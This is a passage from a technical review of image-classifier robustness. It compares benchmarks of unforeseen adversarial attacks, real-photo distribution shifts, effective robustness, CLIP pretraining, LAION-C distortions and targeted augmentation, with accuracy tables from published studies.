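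Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked the same question about worst-case changes. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks, and built a test from six attacks that norm-bounded training normally leaves out: fog, snow, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, a striped noise pattern, and pixel changes bounded in the ℓ1 norm. The fog and snow attacks use gradients to search over the settings of known models of natural variation. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes, and light snow chosen this way exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

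For each attack A, a network's score is

100 × (sum of its accuracies at six strengths of A) / (sum of the best accuracies that training against A achieves at those strengths)

A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as networks trained for that very attack. The table shows what happened as the ℓ∞ budget in training grew:

| Training budget (levels) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
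|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At small budgets, training against one attack also made the networks considerably more robust to others, but beyond a budget of 8 levels they resisted the attack they trained on better and the rest worse. Training against ℓ2 attacks reached an average score of 50.7 and improved the score on every attack except fog. Training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

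Training directly against each attack, by contrast, always produced scores above 80 and often above 90. The scoring formula partly guarantees this, but the gap between 51 and 80 or more still fairly shows how much it helps to know the attack in advance. A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expanded the set to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new.

### Real photographs with one factor changed

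All of those tests use software to alter the images. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses real photographs instead. The researchers searched the web for ten kinds of object with phrases such as "car+hotdog", and kept pictures in which only one factor differed from the training set: the object's shape, pose, texture, surroundings or the weather. The search and labelling took more than 650 hours and yielded 2,632 new images. The researchers then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on ordinary pictures of the ten objects, with and without three common remedies. One of these, style transfer, repaints training images with the textures of artworks.

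| What is new in the test photographs | Standard training | Style transfer | AugMix | Norm-bounded adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 78.9% | 82.1% | 77.9% |
| Surroundings | 78.7% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 79.9% |
| Shape | 73.2% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 71.6% |

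Weather reduced performance the most, which supports targeting it. AugMix recovered 6 of the 16 points lost, even though its alterations include no snow or rain, so generic augmentation helps somewhat in real bad weather.

None of the remedies improved accuracy on new shapes or poses. Zhao and colleagues say the remedies slightly reduced it, though most of the drops are smaller than the spread between runs. In *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), the extended version of the benchmark, AugMix changed accuracy on shape and pose by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. This is probably because these methods change an image's appearance but not the object's geometry. A MUNIT-style G has the same limitation, and even an exact rotation of the picture can't show a car from behind. Zhao and colleagues did better on shape and pose with a network that represents objects in three dimensions, but they tested it on estimating pose,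 not on naming the object.

The extended version also added partly hidden objects. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 58.5 percent on them, the largest drop of all, and the best augmentation raised it only to 59.8 percent. This is a problem for a snow model that draws falling flakes, because snow stuck to a sign partly hides it.

Shifts that occur together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the first version, performance fell 11.4 points with an unusual pose, 16.0 with bad weather, and 35.4 with both, which is more than the 27.4 points that the separate losses add up to. Engstrom and colleagues had found that the losses from rotation and from norm-bounded changes roughly add. Having a G for each named hazard therefore doesn't guarantee much about combinations, unless training also composes the Gs.

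The most harmful factor also depends on the task. For a network that has to find objects as well as name them, unusual surroundings lowered the detection score from 72.6 to 35.6 percent, while bad weather lowered it to 50.7 percent. A developer who chose to train against snow based on the classification results would miss the factor that harms detection more.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest early test of the objection in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if someone altered existing images to create it, and natural if the images are unmodified. By this definition, the rendered snow in CURE-TSR and ImageNet-C is synthetic.

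The seven natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by nearly the same procedure as the original, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. Others compared neighbouring video frames or used photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. The synthetic shifts included 38 image corruptions, style transfer and PGD attacks.

Better models tend to do better on every test set, so a higher score on a shifted one may only reflect higher accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues remove this effect. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a line, β, that predicts acc₂ from acc₁ for 78 models with no special robustness training, after a logit transformation of both accuracies. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that line:

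ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on the original images to 75 percent on the shifted images, and another's falls from 90 to 76 percent. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but if the line predicts 70 percent for the first and 82 percent for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −6 points.

A method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so ρ is not enough on its own. Relative robustness is a second measure, defined as the change in acc₂ that a method brings to a given model. A useful method has to improve both ρ and relative robustness.

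For ImageNetV2, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly. Most of the models with robustness training also lay on it, so their training had not improved their accuracy on ImageNetV2 beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicted. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and the correlation for norm-bounded attacks was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but training on those two gave no substantial effective robustness on the newly collected test sets.

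Norm-bounded training had one success, on neighbouring video frames, where its networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line in two datasets. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinary ones.

The main exception was more varied training data. On the newly collected test sets, a network trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it. Quantity alone wasn't enough, since a network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the line. Cutting the ImageNet training set by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

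This result is strong evidence against treating a good score on rendered corruptions as a sign of general robustness, but much weaker evidence against model-based training for a named hazard such as snow. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in many small ways that nobody can name, so there is no reason to expect a model of snow to help there. The later OOD-CV results suggest that augmentation can help with real weather. Taori and colleagues also found larger gains on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where a combination of AugMix and another augmentation method scored 11.2 points above the line. Their study included no domain generalisation algorithms.

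### Pretraining on web images

Taori and colleagues concluded that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gap. Within a year, CLIP had narrowed it substantially. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP in 2021 to match 400 million web images to their captions. It equalled a standard ResNet-101 on the ordinary ImageNet test, at 76.2 percent, without using ImageNet's labelled training images. It scored 70.1 percent on ImageNetV2, compared with the ResNet's 64.3, and 60.2 percent on a set of sketches, compared with 25.2. Its lead of nearly six points on ImageNetV2, at equal standard accuracy, is more than twice the largest in the 2020 comparison.

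*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to its training data. The size of the collection alone can't explain it, since a random subset of the same data gives lower accuracy but the same effective robustness. The robustness depends on which kinds of images the collection contains.

One suspicion was that the web images included near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing every training image that was closer to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. CLIP's accuracy hardly fell. The same group's *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on about 57 million natural photographs, with no drawings, paintings or other renditions, and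 compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample, of which roughly 8 to 14 percent were renditions. The model trained only on photographs was much less accurate on renditions at every scale the group tried.

The two findings are consistent if CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but not ones similar to the test drawings. On that reading, web pretraining works somewhat like a very broad G. It covers thousands of conditions that nobody listed, but like G, it does not generalize far beyond the kinds of variation in its training data.

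Large-scale pretraining also helped less against a search for the worst case. In tests by Kang and colleagues, pretraining on about a billion Instagram images raised a network's average score on the six unforeseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix raised a smaller network's average from 13.2 to 23.2. On adversarial fog alone, both networks gained about 12 points.

### Is ImageNet-C still a shift?

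Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the LAION web images and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as ImageNet-C. They argue that a network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions, not because it can handle unexpected ones.

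They built a replacement from six distortions chosen to be rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, one lightens and darkens alternate squares, and one covers it with small patches cut from other images ("stickers"). The others use misplaced strips, bent vertical lines and overlapping shapes. Each distortion has five strengths, and the strongest is set so that either people or a mid-sized network can only guess. Nineteen people looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes, so random guesses would be right about 6 percent of the time.

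| Observer | All six distortions | Mosaic | Light and dark squares | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Large transformer, CLIP pretraining | 57.3% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| EVA-G, a very large transformer | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
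| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

This is the best evidence against the strong form of the objection. The large networks had probably never seen these distortions, yet some outperformed the best human, so pretraining must provide more than familiarity with particular corruptions.

Familiarity may still explain part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that some networks handle stickers well because they trained by filling in hidden parts of images. The scores are consistent with this. The EVA and BEiT networks, which trained this way, scored between 35 and 53 percent on stickers, while the five with CLIP pretraining scored between 19 and 25 percent. The stickers cover 66 to 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues think some networks guess the class from the background. This strategy would fail on road signs, because different signs can appear on the same post against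 the same sky.

Li and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. Models perform worse on it, though this could also be because its distortions destroy more information. It is also farther from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, at about 70 units compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Neither check is conclusive, but together with the matching web pictures they make a convincing case that ImageNet-C no longer tests unseen variation for web-trained models. ImageNet-C can still measure how well a model handles fog, and a car maker concerned about fog has no reason to object if the model was trained on it.

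### Vision-language models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, so current systems should score at least as high. Work from 2025 and 2026 still treats corruption as an open problem for models that answer questions about images. *VisMoDAl* (2025) reports that these models often perform worse under distribution shift.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) collects several findings from other groups. In a benchmark with 14 corruptions, robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the most robust. Among 84 CLIP models, the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur. Another group found that as corruption gets stronger, the vectors CLIP assigns to different images move closer together, both within and between classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

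A question-answering model can also give a correct answer that hides its failure to recognise what is in the image. Asked for the colour of a stop sign in thick fog, it can answer "red" without detecting the sign. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) therefore combines low, medium and high severities with two kinds of question, those that depend on the picture and those that depend more on reasoning, to find out when a model relies on language patterns instead of the image.

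### Adapting after deployment

Another alternative is to adapt the network once the new conditions arrive. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features much as MUNIT's instance normalisation does, but with a mean and standard deviation fixed at the end of training. Fog shifts the features' actual statistics away from these fixed values. If a feature averaged 10 in clear weather and averages 14 in fog, subtracting 10 leaves its values 4 too high, on average, for the layers that follow.

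Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that recomputing the batch-normalization statistics on unlabelled test images cut ResNet-50's relative error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 percent. This method needs no model of fog and no retraining, but it needs a batch of images taken under the same conditions, which a car entering a tunnel doesn't have yet. A batch full of one kind of object can also distort the statistics as much as fog does, and recomputing them can't restore the parts of a sign that snow has covered.

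### Where a named variation is still worth modelling

Pretraining and targeted variation don't exclude each other, and LAION-C contains a direct test of the combination. Li and colleagues took the CLIP-pretrained transformer from the table above and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions applied:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
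| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Misplaced strips | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None (ordinary images) | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy on the six distortions rose by 30 points, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.6 points. Even a very large pretrained network can therefore gain a lot from training on a specified variation. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only to prove that the images are still recognisable, and they warn that the network probably learned cues a person wouldn't use. The training and test images came from the same software, as in most tests of model-based training. The six distortions are also fixed procedures, so the result doesn't show that a learned G would do as well.

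CLIP models learn in pretraining to rely on shape, which helps them handle corrupted images, but the study of 84 CLIP models found that further training can also weaken this tendency. VisMoDAl is more selective in how it augments data for image captioning. The developer first identifies which corruptions cause errors and then plans the augmentation around them.

A second reason to name the variation comes from safety engineering. Developers of automated vehicles have to state the conditions in which a system may operate, such as rain up to a certain intensity, and show that it works in them. A model of rain with an adjustable strength lets them test the system in simulated rain of different intensities, and a verifier can check a small network over a whole range of settings. Pretraining does not define a set of conditions to check, even when it gives good average results.

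The case is even stronger for sensors whose images are rare on the web. A network learns little from photographs about speckle in radar images, but there is a physical formula for speckle. Robey learned models of variation for satellite images and tissue slides. The case is weaker where someone has already pretrained a network on a large collection of images from the same kind of sensor.

Targeted training seems suited to devices such as camera chips, which can't run a giant transformer, but small networks may not have the capacity to absorb much extra variation. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, AugMix raised accuracy in bad weather by 6.0 points for ResNet-50 but by only 3.2 for MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones.

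None of this helps with a hazard missing from the list. A later chapter of Robey's thesis uses quantile risk minimisation, which needs no list. It treats the training domains, such as individual wildlife cameras, as a random sample of future domains, and seeks a classifier that does well on most of them, say 90 percent, rather than only on average. The guarantee covers new cameras of the same general sort, but not cameras in a kind of place that the sample could never have included.

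A developer can estimate how well the training carries over to variation the model does not cover by leaving out one hazard, for example by training on snow, rain and haze and testing on real photographs with glare. If accuracy in glare is no better than with standard training, the method has added little robustness beyond those three kinds of weather.
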